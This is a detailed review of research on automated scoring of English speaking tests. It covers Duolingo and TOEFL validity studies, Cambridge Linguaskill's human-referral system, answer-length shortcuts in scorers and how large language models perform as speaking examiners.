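Agreement with trained raters doesn't show how people at a university will judge a candidate's speech. In *Speaking performances, stakeholder perceptions, and test scores*, Isbell, Crowther and Nishizawa played answers by 100 Duolingo test takers to 45 faculty members, 39 administrative staff, 53 graduate students and 53 undergraduates at a university. These 190 listeners rated how easy each speaker was to understand, and how acceptable the speaker's English would be for undergraduate study, group work, graduate study and teaching.

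The average ratings correlated strongly with the official test scores, at .74 to .89 depending on which rating and which Duolingo score the researchers used. Listeners expected much more of a teacher than of an undergraduate, so a minimum score that suits a first-year student may be too low for a teaching assistant. Faculty were more lenient than undergraduates and staff.

This evidence partly fills a gap in the case for automated scoring, because the software's scores ranked speakers in much the same order as university listeners did. However, the listeners heard recordings from the test itself, and the official scores were partly based on those same answers. The study therefore shows that the scores match listeners' judgements of test answers, but not that people speak equally well elsewhere. Isbell and colleagues claim only "some support" for extrapolating beyond the test, while Duolingo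 cites the study in its manual as part of the evidence it calls "robust support".

*Second language speech comprehensibility and acceptability in academic settings* (Crowther, Isbell and Nishizawa, 2023), the companion study, analyses the same recordings, so it is not independent confirmation. Duolingo supplied four answers from each of the 100 speakers, averaging 69 seconds. Each of the 204 listeners heard about 20 recordings, never two from the same speaker. Their average ratings of comprehensibility and academic acceptability correlated at .93, and at .98 in the other analysis.

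The listeners rated comprehensibility and academic suitability together, after hearing short answers about pictures and everyday questions. They had little besides comprehensibility on which to judge academic suitability, so the two ratings could hardly differ much. The link between them is therefore weak evidence that universities simply want students who are easy to understand. Crowther and colleagues mention an experiment by Dalman and Kang (2023) that found a weaker link. In it, 55 American undergraduates judged 20 people with almost perfect TOEFL scores. Comprehensibility and accentedness together explained only 29% of the variation in how acceptable the students found these speakers for group work. The students rarely found them highly acceptable for either group work or teaching.

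Individual listeners also disagreed a great deal. In the companion study, agreement between single listeners was only .27 to .34, where 1 is perfect, although averages over many listeners were reliable. If a test score correlates at .74 to .89 with the average, it would correlate at only about .4 to .5 with one person's rating of one recording. A Duolingo score can therefore predict how a panel would judge a speaker much better than it can predict a particular professor's opinion. Duolingo also sends universities a Speaking Sample with the results, but one admissions tutor's impression of it is probably less reliable than the score it is meant to check.

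The sample consisted of speakers whose first language was Mandarin, Arabic, Spanish, French or Persian, plus three first-language English speakers. None spoke Hindi, Urdu or Bengali, so the study can't show whether listeners would rate speakers of these languages higher than Duolingo's software does. The recordings also come from an older set of tasks that didn't include the simulated conversation.

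### The Hawai'i study of the new TOEFL tasks

Two of the same researchers later studied speech from outside the exam. *Connecting TOEFL Speaking to Speaking at University* (Isbell and Crowther, 2026) reports on 149 international students at the University of Hawai'i, from full-time English learners to graduate students. The students took TOEFL's new repetition and interview tasks. They then met with a researcher in person to describe a graph and answer questions about an eight-minute lecture on bilingualism. Some also submitted recordings of speaking assignments from their own courses, including 65 formal presentations. Experienced English teachers rated how effectively the students communicated.

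| TOEFL task | Graph description (149 students) | Lecture response (149 students) | Course presentation (65 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating sentences | .84 | .84 | .69 |
| Interview | .85 | .83 | .65 |

ETS cites this study as evidence for the new test. The correlations of .83 to .85 come from tasks that students did in a laboratory, although ETS describes them as classroom tasks. For speech from real courses, the correlations were .69 and .65. ETS's reference list shows that the study is the same work as *Investigating the Real-World Relevance of an Academic English Speaking Test*, which appeared online in *Language Testing* in July 2026. The study concerns TOEFL and provides no evidence about Duolingo's scorer.

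With only 65 presentations, the 95% confidence interval for the .69 correlation is wide, from about .54 to .80, so the small advantage of repetition over the interview is not meaningful. Unlike lab tasks, presentations can be rehearsed, and their topics and difficulty vary from course to course, which would lower the correlation. Even so, correlations of this size between a few minutes of testing and a real presentation are good evidence that TOEFL scores give some indication of how students speak at university.

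Isbell and Crowther also compared the language that students used in the test and outside it. Students who spoke more fluently and accurately in the test generally did so outside it too. Correlations for sentence complexity were small to moderate, and some other features hardly correlated at all. Scores on these tasks may therefore predict fluent, accurate speech better than they predict the longer, more qualified sentences that academic arguments often need.

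Isbell lists a $94,734.50 grant from ETS to study how speaking scores on TOEFL Essentials, the source of ETS's new tasks, relate to speech in academic settings. The grant appears to have funded this work. He also lists a commission from Duolingo for research on test preparation. Such funding is common in language testing, partly because test providers control the recordings and scores that researchers need. Isbell and Crowther still reported the lower figures for course presentations, and ETS published them on its own site in February 2026, though its article two months later gave only the higher figures.

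### Borderline applicants, grades and live discussion

The students in Hawai'i ranged from people still learning English full-time to graduate students. A wide range raises correlations, because it is easy to tell very weak speakers from very strong ones. Admissions staff mostly have to decide about applicants near the minimum, whose abilities are much closer together. If the relationship between score and performance is equally tight all along the scale, the correlation in a narrower group is

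$$r_{\text{narrow}}=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the full group and $u$ is the narrower group's standard deviation of scores divided by the full group's. With $r$ at .84 and half the spread, the correlation drops to .61. At 62% of the spread it would be .69, the same as for the course presentations. So if the students who gave presentations were more alike in ability than the whole sample, that alone could explain the lower figure.

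Grades are a less direct test of extrapolation. Duolingo's own researchers compared students admitted to four American universities with Duolingo, IELTS or TOEFL scores. Average grades were nearly the same, ranging across the universities from 3.48 to 3.72 for the 541 Duolingo students and from 3.47 to 3.75 for the 557 IELTS students. The manual infers that Duolingo scores predict academic success as well as scores on the other tests do. But similar averages show only that the universities' minimum scores let in students who did about equally well. To demonstrate prediction, the researchers would need to show that students with higher scores got higher grades. Even that would be weak evidence about speaking, since much of a student's grade may come from written work. The manual also reports that a study by McGehee and Isbell, *Relationships between English proficiency test scores and academic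 outcomes*, found similar grades across tests at Hawai'i.

None of these studies recorded students in a live seminar. The listeners who judged Duolingo answers couldn't ask a speaker to repeat something, as a classmate could, and the speakers couldn't see when a listener looked confused and try again. The lecture task in Hawai'i came closest to a seminar, because a researcher asked the questions in person.

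*What scores from monologic speaking tests can(not) tell us about interactional competence* (2022) compares scores from the old TOEFL speaking section with scores for interaction. The correlation was .76 overall, but .57 among the people most like typical TOEFL candidates, which leaves about two thirds of the variation in their interaction scores unexplained. People with the same TOEFL score differed widely in how well they interacted. The speaking scores did not capture how well people adapted what they said to the listener, or whether they suited their requests and objections to their relationship with the other person. A student needs both skills to disagree with a supervisor.

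## Cambridge's automated markers: human referral and reliance on answer length

Linguaskill is an online English test that Cambridge sells to universities and employers. Around 2020, software scored the speaking test, and human examiners took over when a score looked unreliable (Xu, Brenchley and colleagues, 2020, *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test*). Candidates answered personal questions, read sentences aloud, gave two one-minute talks and offered opinions on a scenario. Nobody replied to them, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the score did not directly measure how well someone interacts.

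### How a doubtful score reached an examiner

Cambridge's software was a feature-based scorer. With each score, it also produced three numbers that indicated how far to trust the result:

- *Assessment Quality* depended on how closely the answer resembled those in the training data.
- *Language Quality* was the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcript.
- *Audio Quality* reflected noise, distortion and other recording problems.

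Cambridge set a threshold for each number. For example, it might refer any test with a Language Quality below 0.9 to an examiner. Under two more rules, it referred tests with very high or very low scores, because the software was too harsh on strong speakers and too lenient on weak ones. An examiner marked every test that met at least one of the five rules, and the examiner's score replaced the machine's. Cambridge also used the new marks to train the software further.

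Choosing the threshold means trading cost against error. In an invented example, software scores 1,000 tests and puts 100 candidates at the wrong level. A test with an examiner costs £5, and examiners are always right.

| Refer tests with confidence below | Tests referred | Wrong levels corrected | Wrong levels released | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0 | 0 | 100 | £0 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 45 | 55 | £500 |
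| 0.8 | 300 | 80 | 20 | £1,500 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 96 | 4 | £3,000 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | £5,000 |

The first £500 pays for 45 corrections, at about £11 each. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 costs another £1,500 and corrects only 16 more results, at about £94 each. At a threshold of 0.9, the system refers 96% of the wrong results (its *recall*). Of the 600 tests it refers, 96 were wrong, or 16% (its *precision*), so examiners mostly confirm scores that were right.

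### The results from 2020 and 2021

Cambridge compared machine and examiner scores for 9,286 tests. Without referral, the software gave the same CEFR level as the examiners in 56.8% of tests and was off by more than one level in 3.4%. Cambridge tried every combination of thresholds for the five rules and chose one that caught 96% of these large errors. With referral, exact agreement on levels rose to 95.6%, and agreement to within one level rose to 100%.

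Those two figures are a poor measure of the software, because a referred test counts as agreement once the examiner's score replaces the machine's. Xu and colleagues also report that the average error with referral is 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Two examiners typically differ by more than that, so the average must include many tests with an error of zero.

The report describes the share of tests that examiners marked only as "a large proportion", but its other figures allow an estimate. Disagreements fell from 43.2% of all tests to 4.4%, so examiners must have marked at least 38.8%. If the rules had been no better than chance at finding disagreements, the share would have been about 90%. The average error fell from 0.64 to 0.16. If the machine scores that Cambridge released had half the average error of machine scores in general, only about a quarter of candidates got a machine score.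 The 95.6% agreement therefore probably came from a test that humans mostly marked. Cambridge also chose the thresholds using these same tests, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

The rules did catch candidates who cheated by not speaking English. In a subset of 284 tests, a cut-off on Language Quality identified all 19 that contained non-English speech. An accent that the recogniser handles badly would also lower the Language Quality value, but the candidate would at least get a human marker, which is better than a low machine score.

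Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing L2 English speaking using automated scoring technology*, added a more informative way to report errors, called *limits of agreement*. Researchers take the difference between machine and examiner scores for each candidate, and calculate the range that should contain 95% of those differences:

$$\text{limits}=\text{average difference}\pm 1.96\times\text{standard deviation of the differences}$$

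If the average difference in the 2020 data was close to zero, the error of 0.64 gives limits of about ±1.25 points, or roughly one CEFR level either way. An admissions office can use these limits more easily than a correlation. The 2021 study found the software very consistent but slightly more lenient than the examiners, particularly with weak speakers. It also found that Language Quality helped predict when machine scores were unreliable.

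In Cambridge English's *There are many ways to assess someone's ability to speak English*, Xu says that the hybrid approach "keeps a human in the loop at all times". That is true of the system as a whole, but no human checked the score of a candidate whose test met none of the five rules.

### Better confidence estimates, tested on essays

In *Enhancing Marker Scoring Accuracy through Ordinal Confidence Modelling in Educational Assessments*, Chakravarty, Brenchley and colleagues at Cambridge (2025) tried to release more machine scores without releasing more incorrect CEFR levels. They used essays from one high-stakes English exam, so their results apply to speech only by analogy. Each candidate wrote two essays worth up to 40 points in total, and the exam converts that total to one of three CEFR levels.

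A second model, trained on more than 230,000 essays, estimated whether the first model's score would put the candidate at the right level. The best design gave every possible score a probability and added up those within the level. Suppose a level runs from 24 to 31 points and the software gives a candidate 30. If the second model assigns a combined probability of .82 to the scores in that range, the confidence is .82. A score of 27 would usually get a higher value because it is further from the boundary, so a small error would not change the level. The researchers also tried training methods that penalise a guess more heavily the further it is from the right answer.

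They tested the models on 322 candidates whose essays 15 examiners had all marked:

| Confidence model | Scores released at 100% agreement on levels | Scores released at 95% agreement | How often a right score ranked above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distance penalty | 30% | 92% | 85% |
| Linear penalty | 47% | 98% | 56% |
| Exponential penalty | 41% | 99% | 74% |

Chakravarty and colleagues emphasise the 47% and the 99%, but neither figure is convincing. The model behind the 47% ranked a right score above a wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also worse than the plain model at predicting the less common levels.

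The 99% doesn't fit the other figures. Without referral, the software put 27 of the 322 candidates at the wrong level. To reach 95% agreement, examiners would have to correct at least 11 of those results. But if the system released 99% of the 644 essays, examiners saw only about six, so they could correct at most about six candidates' results. The plain model's 30% is a safer guide to how many scores software could release with hardly any errors, though it comes from a single small sample.

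The share may be lower for speech. IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* describes automated marking as generally more achievable for writing than for speaking. IELTS recommends research on confidence measures, and human marking wherever confidence is low.

Setting a threshold on a large language model's stated confidence would not pick out the answers that examiners most need to check. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), models from three companies rated their confidence from 0 to 100 for each mark they gave to written work. Each model gave nearly the same rating every time, averaging about 60 for Claude, 88 for Gemini and 77 for GPT. Claude's ratings were unrelated to the size of its errors, while Gemini and GPT made slightly larger errors when they reported higher confidence.

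### Who marks Linguaskill now

Cambridge phased in a new Linguaskill in 2024 and 2025 and presents it as suitable for high-stakes uses such as university admission. The test covers levels B1 to C2, and its speaking tasks are closer to academic work. Cambridge English's *Speaking For New Linguaskill and New Linguaskill Business* lists tasks in which candidates summarise a tutorial or meeting, make a recommendation based on written and visual information, and weigh arguments for and against a position.

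Human examiners mark these answers. According to Cambridge English's *Quality Assurance for Linguaskill Speaking & Writing* (February 2025), at least three examiners share the marking of each candidate's test, so one harsh examiner can't decide the result. Software has a smaller part, in the "statistical and automarker checks" that Cambridge runs before it releases results. In 2020, software marked first and humans checked. Results used to arrive within 48 hours, but Cambridge English now gives a minimum of three working days.

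The change may be temporary. Cambridge's 2025 annual report, *Where your world grows*, lists automated markers for the new test as "in development". Cambridge already uses hybrid marking for the writing papers of some digital exams at levels B1 to C1, according to Cambridge English's *A guide to hybrid marking of Writing*. Cambridge English also advertises Linguaskill as "powered by artificial intelligence", so a university might wrongly conclude that software marks the speaking. Admissions staff reading a test report from the older version have a different problem, because its speaking score may come from software or from an examiner.

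### Answer length as a shortcut

A padded answer could fail to be referred to a human marker. If a candidate keeps repeating the same point, the audio may still be clear and the transcript accurate, and the answer may resemble the long, good answers in the training data. The automated marker could then give it a high score with high confidence, as it could with a memorised template.

In July 2026 Gao and colleagues published a Cambridge-funded study of how closely the scores from two end-to-end systems follow answer length. They used the Speak & Improve corpus, which comes from a Cambridge website where learners practise speaking. The learners answer personal questions, give opinions, describe diagrams and respond to questions on a topic. Their scores run from 1 to 6, roughly A1 to C1 and above.

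One scorer read a transcript and the other took the audio. The table gives rank correlations with four properties of the answers:

| | Word count | Number of different words | Speaking time | Recogniser's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners' marks | .66 | .68 | .45 | .66 |
| Text scorer | .87 | .91 | – | .65 |
| Audio scorer | .78 | – | .71 | .51 |

Gao and colleagues define a shortcut by comparing two such correlations. With $h$ for the human marks, $m$ for the machine scores and $z$ for a property such as word count, a shortcut exists when

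$$\rho(m,z)\gg\rho(h,z)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Both scorers meet this definition for length. Neither relies too much on the recogniser's confidence. A large language model without fine-tuning came closer to the examiners on word count, at .73.

Answer length is evidence of speaking ability, so a scorer that ignored it entirely would lose useful information. Beginners run out of words, and saying 130 words in a minute requires finding vocabulary and building sentences quickly. That is why the examiners' own marks correlate with word count at .66.

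But answer length is also easy to fake. Gao and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which someone submitted an essay that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. The automated scorer gave it the highest possible score, and the human reader gave it the lowest. A speaker can do something similar by talking without pausing while saying very little. A scorer that favours length could also disadvantage good candidates on the new Linguaskill's summary task, which asks them to convey key points "clearly and concisely".

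The usual check, correlation with human marks, does not reveal the weakness, because longer answers are usually better among learners who aren't trying to trick anyone. The text scorer's correlation with the examiners, .76, looks respectable. A *partial correlation* estimates how well the scorer agrees with examiners when word count is held constant:

$$\frac{\rho(h,m)-\rho(h,z)\,\rho(m,z)}{\sqrt{(1-\rho(h,z)^2)(1-\rho(m,z)^2)}}=\frac{.758-.659\times.872}{\sqrt{(1-.659^2)(1-.872^2)}}\approx .50$$

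Some drop is inevitable because answers of equal length differ less in quality, but a correlation of .50 is a much weaker basis for deciding between two applicants who both spoke for the full minute.

The difference between .66 and .87 is less damning than it looks, however. Examiners' marks reflect things that the scorer can't detect, such as a clever argument, as well as the examiners' own random errors. The scorer's predictions contain neither, so what remains follows length more closely. For a scorer that makes the best possible use of its information, including length, statistical theory predicts a correlation with length of

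$$\frac{\rho(h,z)}{\rho(h,m)}=\frac{.659}{.758}\approx .87$$

The text scorer's correlation is almost exactly that, although the rule is only approximate for rank correlations. The definition of a shortcut would therefore include almost any imperfect scorer that used length sensibly. The text scorer probably gives length about the right weight for honest learners on a practice website. In an exam, where candidates have a reason to pad their answers, the same weight could be far too high.

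### Training a scorer to rely less on length

Developers can reduce the weight of word count in a feature-based scorer directly, because it is one of the inputs. An end-to-end scorer has no such input to adjust. Gao and colleagues instead changed what training tries to minimise:

$$L=-\rho(m,h)+\lambda\,\rho(m,z)$$

The first term rewards agreement with examiners. The second penalises scores that correlate with answer length, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Both terms use ranks because word counts can exceed 100 while scores stop at 6. Ranks change in jumps, so the researchers used a smooth approximation of them for training.

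Suppose there are two possible versions of a scorer, and training selects the one with the lower $L$. Version A agrees with examiners at .76 and follows length at .87. For version B, the values are .74 and .66. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, $L$ is about −.717 for A and −.707 for B, so training selects A. With $\lambda$ at 0.13, $L$ is about −.647 for A and −.654 for B, so training selects B.

Gao and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0 to 0.30. The text scorer's correlation with word count fell to the examiners' level at a weight of about 0.13, and the audio scorer's correlation with speaking time did so at about 0.17. Gao and colleagues describe the text scorer's agreement with the examiners as still competitive and the audio scorer's loss of agreement as moderate. The training formula favours a loss of agreement only if the penalty falls by more, so the text scorer should lose at most 0.13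 × (.87 − .66), or roughly .03, and the audio scorer at most roughly .04.

Beyond those points, agreement fell more sharply. The correlation with the recogniser's confidence barely changed until the penalty was large, so at moderate settings the method does not make the scorer worse at everything. The text scorer's reliance on the number of different words also fell, unsurprisingly, since this number tracks word count almost exactly.

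A test provider could choose a larger penalty to deter padding, which Gao and colleagues call the "malpractice-suppression" mode. Candidates who speak at length because they have a lot to say would then get less credit than examiners would give them. Matching the examiners' reliance on length seems fairer, but padding might still work. The correlation between length and score describes a whole group of answers, so a scorer could match the examiners' correlation and still give a high score to one long, repetitive answer.

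The study did not test padded answers. Researchers could add a repeated sentence or two to real recordings and check whether the scores rise and whether a confidence model sends the new versions to an examiner. The result would matter more for some tests than for others. The correlations for these two scorers don't apply to the 2020 Linguaskill marker because it was feature-based, and providers of other tests would have to run the comparison on their own systems.

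## Large language models as speaking examiners

A large language model can score speaking from a transcript (a text model) or from the recording (a speech model). Developers can fine-tune either kind on answers that examiners have marked.

Suppose a candidate pauses for four seconds, then says "um, the results were surprising" in a monotone. The text model receives the words without the pause or intonation, and it receives the "um" only if the recogniser has kept it. The speech model receives all of this, although it may not use it. Fine-tuning brings a model's scores closer to the examiners' marks by changing how it weighs the information it already has, without adding any about the answer.

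### Scoring from a transcript

In *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs*, Bannò, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the transcript design on the Speak & Improve corpus. They work at Cambridge, with funding from the university's test provider. Whisper transcribed the answers. Qwen2.5-72B, the same untrained model that Gao and colleagues compared with their own scorers, then matched each transcript to the CEFR's descriptions of ten qualities, such as grammatical accuracy, vocabulary range and coherence. The researchers left out pronunciation because a transcript gives no direct evidence of it.

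For each quality, the model gives every level a probability, and the researchers take the weighted average:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k p_k v_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of level $k$, and $v_k$ is its value, from 1 for A1 to 6 for C2. If the model gives B1 a probability of .2, B2 .5 and C1 .3, the score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1, just above B2. The final score is the average across the ten qualities and then across the four parts of the test.

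| Scorer | Human marks used in training | Correlation with examiners (300 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, an older and much smaller text model | Speak & Improve | .73 |
| Qwen2-Audio, a speech model | Linguaskill, reading aloud only | .75 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a text model | None | .76 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speak & Improve | .82 |

The untrained text model did well for a scorer without audio, presumably because good grammar and good delivery often go together. It could still overrate a candidate with excellent grammar and halting, monotonous speech.

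The order of the descriptions also affected the model's ratings, although it should not. The researchers shuffled the descriptions three times and averaged the results. Vocabulary ratings hardly changed, but those for grammatical accuracy and for adapting language to the social situation changed noticeably.

Bannò and colleagues then used regression to find the best weight for each of the ten scores, which raised the correlation to .77. The weight for precision of expression was negative in all four parts of the test. The ten scores overlap so much that regression gives some of them odd weights, as it can with SpeechRater's measurements, so the negative weight surely doesn't mean that examiners penalize precision. Because of this overlap, the ten ratings a learner receives from such a system may not be separate pieces of evidence.

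### Scoring from the recording without training

Much of the published research on scoring directly from recordings uses Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024. In *Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using Speech Large Language Models* (2025), also funded by Cambridge's test provider, Ma, Qian and colleagues had the model match Linguaskill answers to one of six level descriptions, labelled A to F. Without fine-tuning, it mostly picked C or D, the middle options. Even when the researchers calculated scores from its probabilities for all six options, its scores for whole tests correlated at only .64 with the examiners' marks.

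The model did worse on single sentences. In *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave it recordings of 5,000 sentences that 250 Mandarin-speaking children and adults had read aloud, along with the text and marking criteria. Five experts had rated each sentence from 0 to 10. The model's scores for pronunciation accuracy were within two points of the experts' in 87% of cases, which Parikh and colleagues call strong agreement.

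That figure means very little, because most of the sentences were good. The experts gave only 863 of them 6 or less for accuracy, so a scorer that awarded 8 every time would have been within two points of the experts on at least 83% of the sentences. The model gave none of those 863 a score of 6 or less. Its scores correlated with the experts' ratings at .21 at best, and at only .05 for fluency. The researchers suggest that training such models to be helpful and polite may discourage low scores, and that the training data probably include few examples of poor pronunciation.

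Larger commercial models have also had trouble with learners' speech. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEnded*, collected free answers from Mandarin speakers practising English with a chatbot, and three people rated 1,000 of them. Correlations between human and machine scores were:

| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Prosody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .40 | .45 | .34 |
| Gemini 2.5 | .35 | .48 | .32 |

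The newer version was not clearly better. Gemini 2.0 gave too many answers the middle score of 3 and very few a 1 or a 5. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, which lowers the correlations, but not enough to explain how low they are. ChatGPT-5 showed a similar tendency in Youn's *AI-based L2 Pragmatic Speaking Assessment*. Its scores for 50 learners correlated moderately with those of five trained raters but covered a narrower range, and it scored off-task answers inconsistently.

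Still, current models may do better than these. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, tested how much 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro use the sound of a recording. They asked each question twice, once with the original recording and once with a synthetic voice reading the same words. If accuracy falls with the synthetic voice, the model was probably using something in the original besides the words.

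Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 75% of questions about patterns such as stress and intonation, 26 percentage points more than with the synthetic voice. The open models averaged 34%, only 3 points more than with that voice. Their internal values often contained the information they needed, but their answers didn't reflect it. Gemma-4 12B got 49% of pitch comparisons right, no better than guessing, yet a simple classifier could read the correct answer from the model's internal values 98% of the time. Extra training raised another open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, from 34% to 78% on the stress and intonation questions, slightly above Gemini.

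These were general listening questions, and a model that can identify the stressed word in a sentence may still be a poor judge of whether a learner stressed the right one. But the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open models is large enough that Qwen2-Audio's results are a poor guide to today's best models. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Omni on spoken conversation, while the studies of learners' speech above used older models. Researchers would have to run current models on the same marked recordings to find out whether they still overrate weak speakers.

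### Fine-tuning on examiners' marks

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on 31,476 marked Linguaskill tests and compared it with other scorers on 1,049 new ones:

| Scorer | Input | Fine-tuned | Correlation with examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Recording | No | .640 |
| wav2vec 2.0, an earlier speech model | Recording | Yes | .934 |
| BERT | Transcript | Yes | .942 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Recording | Yes | .954 |

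Fine-tuning on thousands of examiners' marks raised Qwen2-Audio's correlation with examiners by .31. Its correlation was then .012 higher than that of BERT, which had only the transcript. Training on the marks therefore improved agreement with examiners far more than hearing the speech did.

The .954 figure also depends on the test. The same kind of fine-tuned model reached only .824 on Speak & Improve recordings. Too little training can't be the reason, since the model was trained on the full set of Linguaskill tests. The recordings or the marks must differ between the two tests. Speak & Improve may cover a narrower range of levels, or its marks may be less consistent. A university should therefore ask for results on the test it accepts.

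When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio only on sentences read aloud, its scores for the whole test still correlated at .911. They take this as a sign that it can assess grammar and word choice. However, BERT reached .888 when trained only on transcripts of these readings. Because the sentences were set, the transcripts differed between candidates in little except slips and recognition errors. When candidates range from beginners to advanced speakers, almost any sign of general ability gives a high correlation.

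*CASA* (Phan, Lähteenmäki and colleagues, 2026), a Finnish-led study, combined sound and text in a smaller system. Whisper transcribes the answer, and a second component summarises the sound and estimates the candidate's level from it. A small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, then produces one score from the summary, the estimate, the question, the transcript, the marking criteria and three measurements (length, share of silence and speaking rate). The researchers fine-tuned the system on Speak & Improve marks.

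They present this design as easier to interpret because it separates delivery from content, but it separates the inputs more clearly than the scores. Speak & Improve has no separate marks for delivery, so the sound component learned to predict the overall mark. A teacher therefore shouldn't report its estimate as a pronunciation score.

CASA's typical error (root mean squared error) on the test set was 0.358 points, on a scale where one point is one CEFR level. The previous record was 0.360. When the researchers trained the system ten times, the errors ranged from 0.357 to 0.377, so the 0.002-point improvement is well within chance variation. Phan and colleagues claim no meaningful gain in accuracy, but CASA is about half the size of the system that set the previous record.

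The typical error was 0.29 at B2 but 0.55 at C1, which is above the average and more than half a level. A selective programme that requires C1 for admission would be relying on the scorer at one of the levels where it is least accurate.

The researchers also used CASA's language model, without fine-tuning it for this purpose, to check whether answers were on topic. When they replaced the real questions with one about nuclear reactors, the model flagged 99.9% of the answers as irrelevant. When they paired answers with real questions from other parts of the test, it flagged 97.3%. Each judgement took under a tenth of a second. The check resembles the one that ETS could run on TOEFL's interview. But a model that flagged every answer would score 100% on both tests, and the researchers do not report how often the model wrongly flagged answers paired with the questions test-takers had actually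 been asked. A test provider would need that rate before using the model to refer answers to examiners.

### Timing measurements and single human raters

All the correlations so far compare machine scores with human marks, and human raters may not agree well with each other. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Eichi Uehara of the speech-technology company Aflo Technologies used an archive in which about 80 trained raters had each scored the same speakers. The recordings are 90-second role-plays between a learner and an interviewer about part-time jobs. Uehara scored 130 of these recordings after separating each learner's words from the interviewer's.

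The basic scorer uses no language model. It combines five measurements, whose correlations with the raters' average mark for fluency were:

| Measurement | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Words spoken between one pause and the next | .75 |
| Share of time spent silent | −.72 |
| Words per second, including pauses | .68 |
| Speech recogniser's confidence | .60 |
| Rate of long pauses | −.58 |
| All five combined | .76 |

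Uehara combined the measurements by putting them on a common scale, reversing the sign of those where a higher value means less fluent speech, and averaging them. Uehara decided the signs in advance from earlier research and did not fit the weights to the human marks. How fast people spoke between pauses hardly mattered, with a correlation of .08.

A text model, DeepSeek-chat, also rated fluency from the transcript and information about pauses. Combining its rating with the five measurements raised the correlation from .76 to .82. The gain of .054 (95% confidence interval .017 to .108) is probably real but may be small. DeepSeek-chat gave only about six different scores, which left 27% of all pairs of speakers tied, and the measurements separated many of the tied speakers.

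Individual raters' marks correlated with the consensus at .62 on average, which is why the title claims to beat a human. But a few poor raters pull that average down. The median rater reached .73 and the best .88, and the blend did better than 81% of the raters.

A test provider could also roughly match the blend by averaging the marks of four raters like those in the archive. The correlations between raters imply that one rater's marks have a reliability of .37. By the formula for combining tasks, which also works for raters, the average of four has a reliability of .70 and an expected correlation with the consensus of about .83. Examiners in large tests also tend to be more consistent than these raters. Duolingo's raters correlated at .85 with each other, whereas two raters in this archive typically correlated at about .40. The study shows that a simple scorer can rank learners' fluency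 better than most individual raters in the archive, but not better than an examiner in a well-run test.

Fluency is also only one of the ten qualities that the raters marked. The five measurements correlated at .69 with the marks for logicality, although pauses and speaking rate don't measure logic. Raters tended to give fluent speakers higher marks for everything. With the overall mark held constant, the correlation with fluency was still .44, but the correlation with logicality dropped to −.17. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because among people with the same overall mark, those who do better on one quality tend to do worse on another. A provider could still cite the .69 correlation to present scores from this system as measures of logic.

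Uehara also tested whether the language model rates fluency better when the prompt shows where the pauses fall, and found no reliable difference. Showing their positions seems likely to help, because listeners mind a pause in the middle of a clause more than one at the end. The first version of the prompt gave only totals and averages for the pauses, the second marked each pause in the transcript, and the third also told the model to give more weight to pauses in mid-clause and before rare words. The correlations were .77, .71 and .69, but with 130 speakers the comparison could miss differences smaller than about .10 to .15. The test also covered only one text model, which had to judge timing from numbers in a transcript, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for a speech model that processes the audio.

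The check by first language has too few speakers to show much. Six groups had 18 to 20 speakers, and the correlation between the five measurements and the fluency marks ranged from .40 for the Taiwanese group to .94 for the Thai group. The confidence interval for the Taiwanese group runs from −.16 to .85, which includes both no correlation and a strong one. The other four groups, from Hong Kong, Malaysia, Pakistan and the Philippines, had four speakers each, too few for any estimate. Uehara does not claim fairness on this basis. Even with larger groups, such a claim would also require comparing average machine and human scores, as in the usual subgroup check.

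### Written reasons for a score

Language models can also give written reasons for their scores, which a weighted sum can't do. A candidate who misses a minimum score would surely want to know why. But a reason is useful only if it describes the recording correctly, and it explains the score only if the score depended on what it mentions.

*A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Qwen2-Audio fine-tuned to rate sentences, words and individual sounds, and then to write a justification. The justification's tone was negative for 88% of the sentences whose pronunciation the model had rated as poor, and never positive, but it was negative for only 45% of those that human raters had judged poor. Many weak speakers therefore received neutral comments that would not tell them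 how much they needed to improve.

The model seldom mentioned particular words or sounds, and its comments on them often didn't match its own ratings or the human ones. For example, it wrote that "TROOPS has a slight error in the second letter". Because this comment refers to a letter instead of a sound, the model may have based it on the spelling rather than the recording.

Parikh and colleagues' model writes its justification after its ratings, so the justification can be fitted to a score already given. Researchers could test whether the stated reasons affect the score by editing recordings. If the justification cites long pauses, they could cut the pauses and see whether the score rises.

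Some reasons are also so general that they would be true of most test takers. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini's comments on accuracy often mentioned specific words, but its comments on fluency and prosody were repetitive. The most typical comment for a fluency score of 3 was that the speech "contains pauses and hesitations, which impact the fluency". A scorer like Uehara's basic one can give a more exact explanation, such as that the candidate was silent for 40% of the time and how much that lowered the score.

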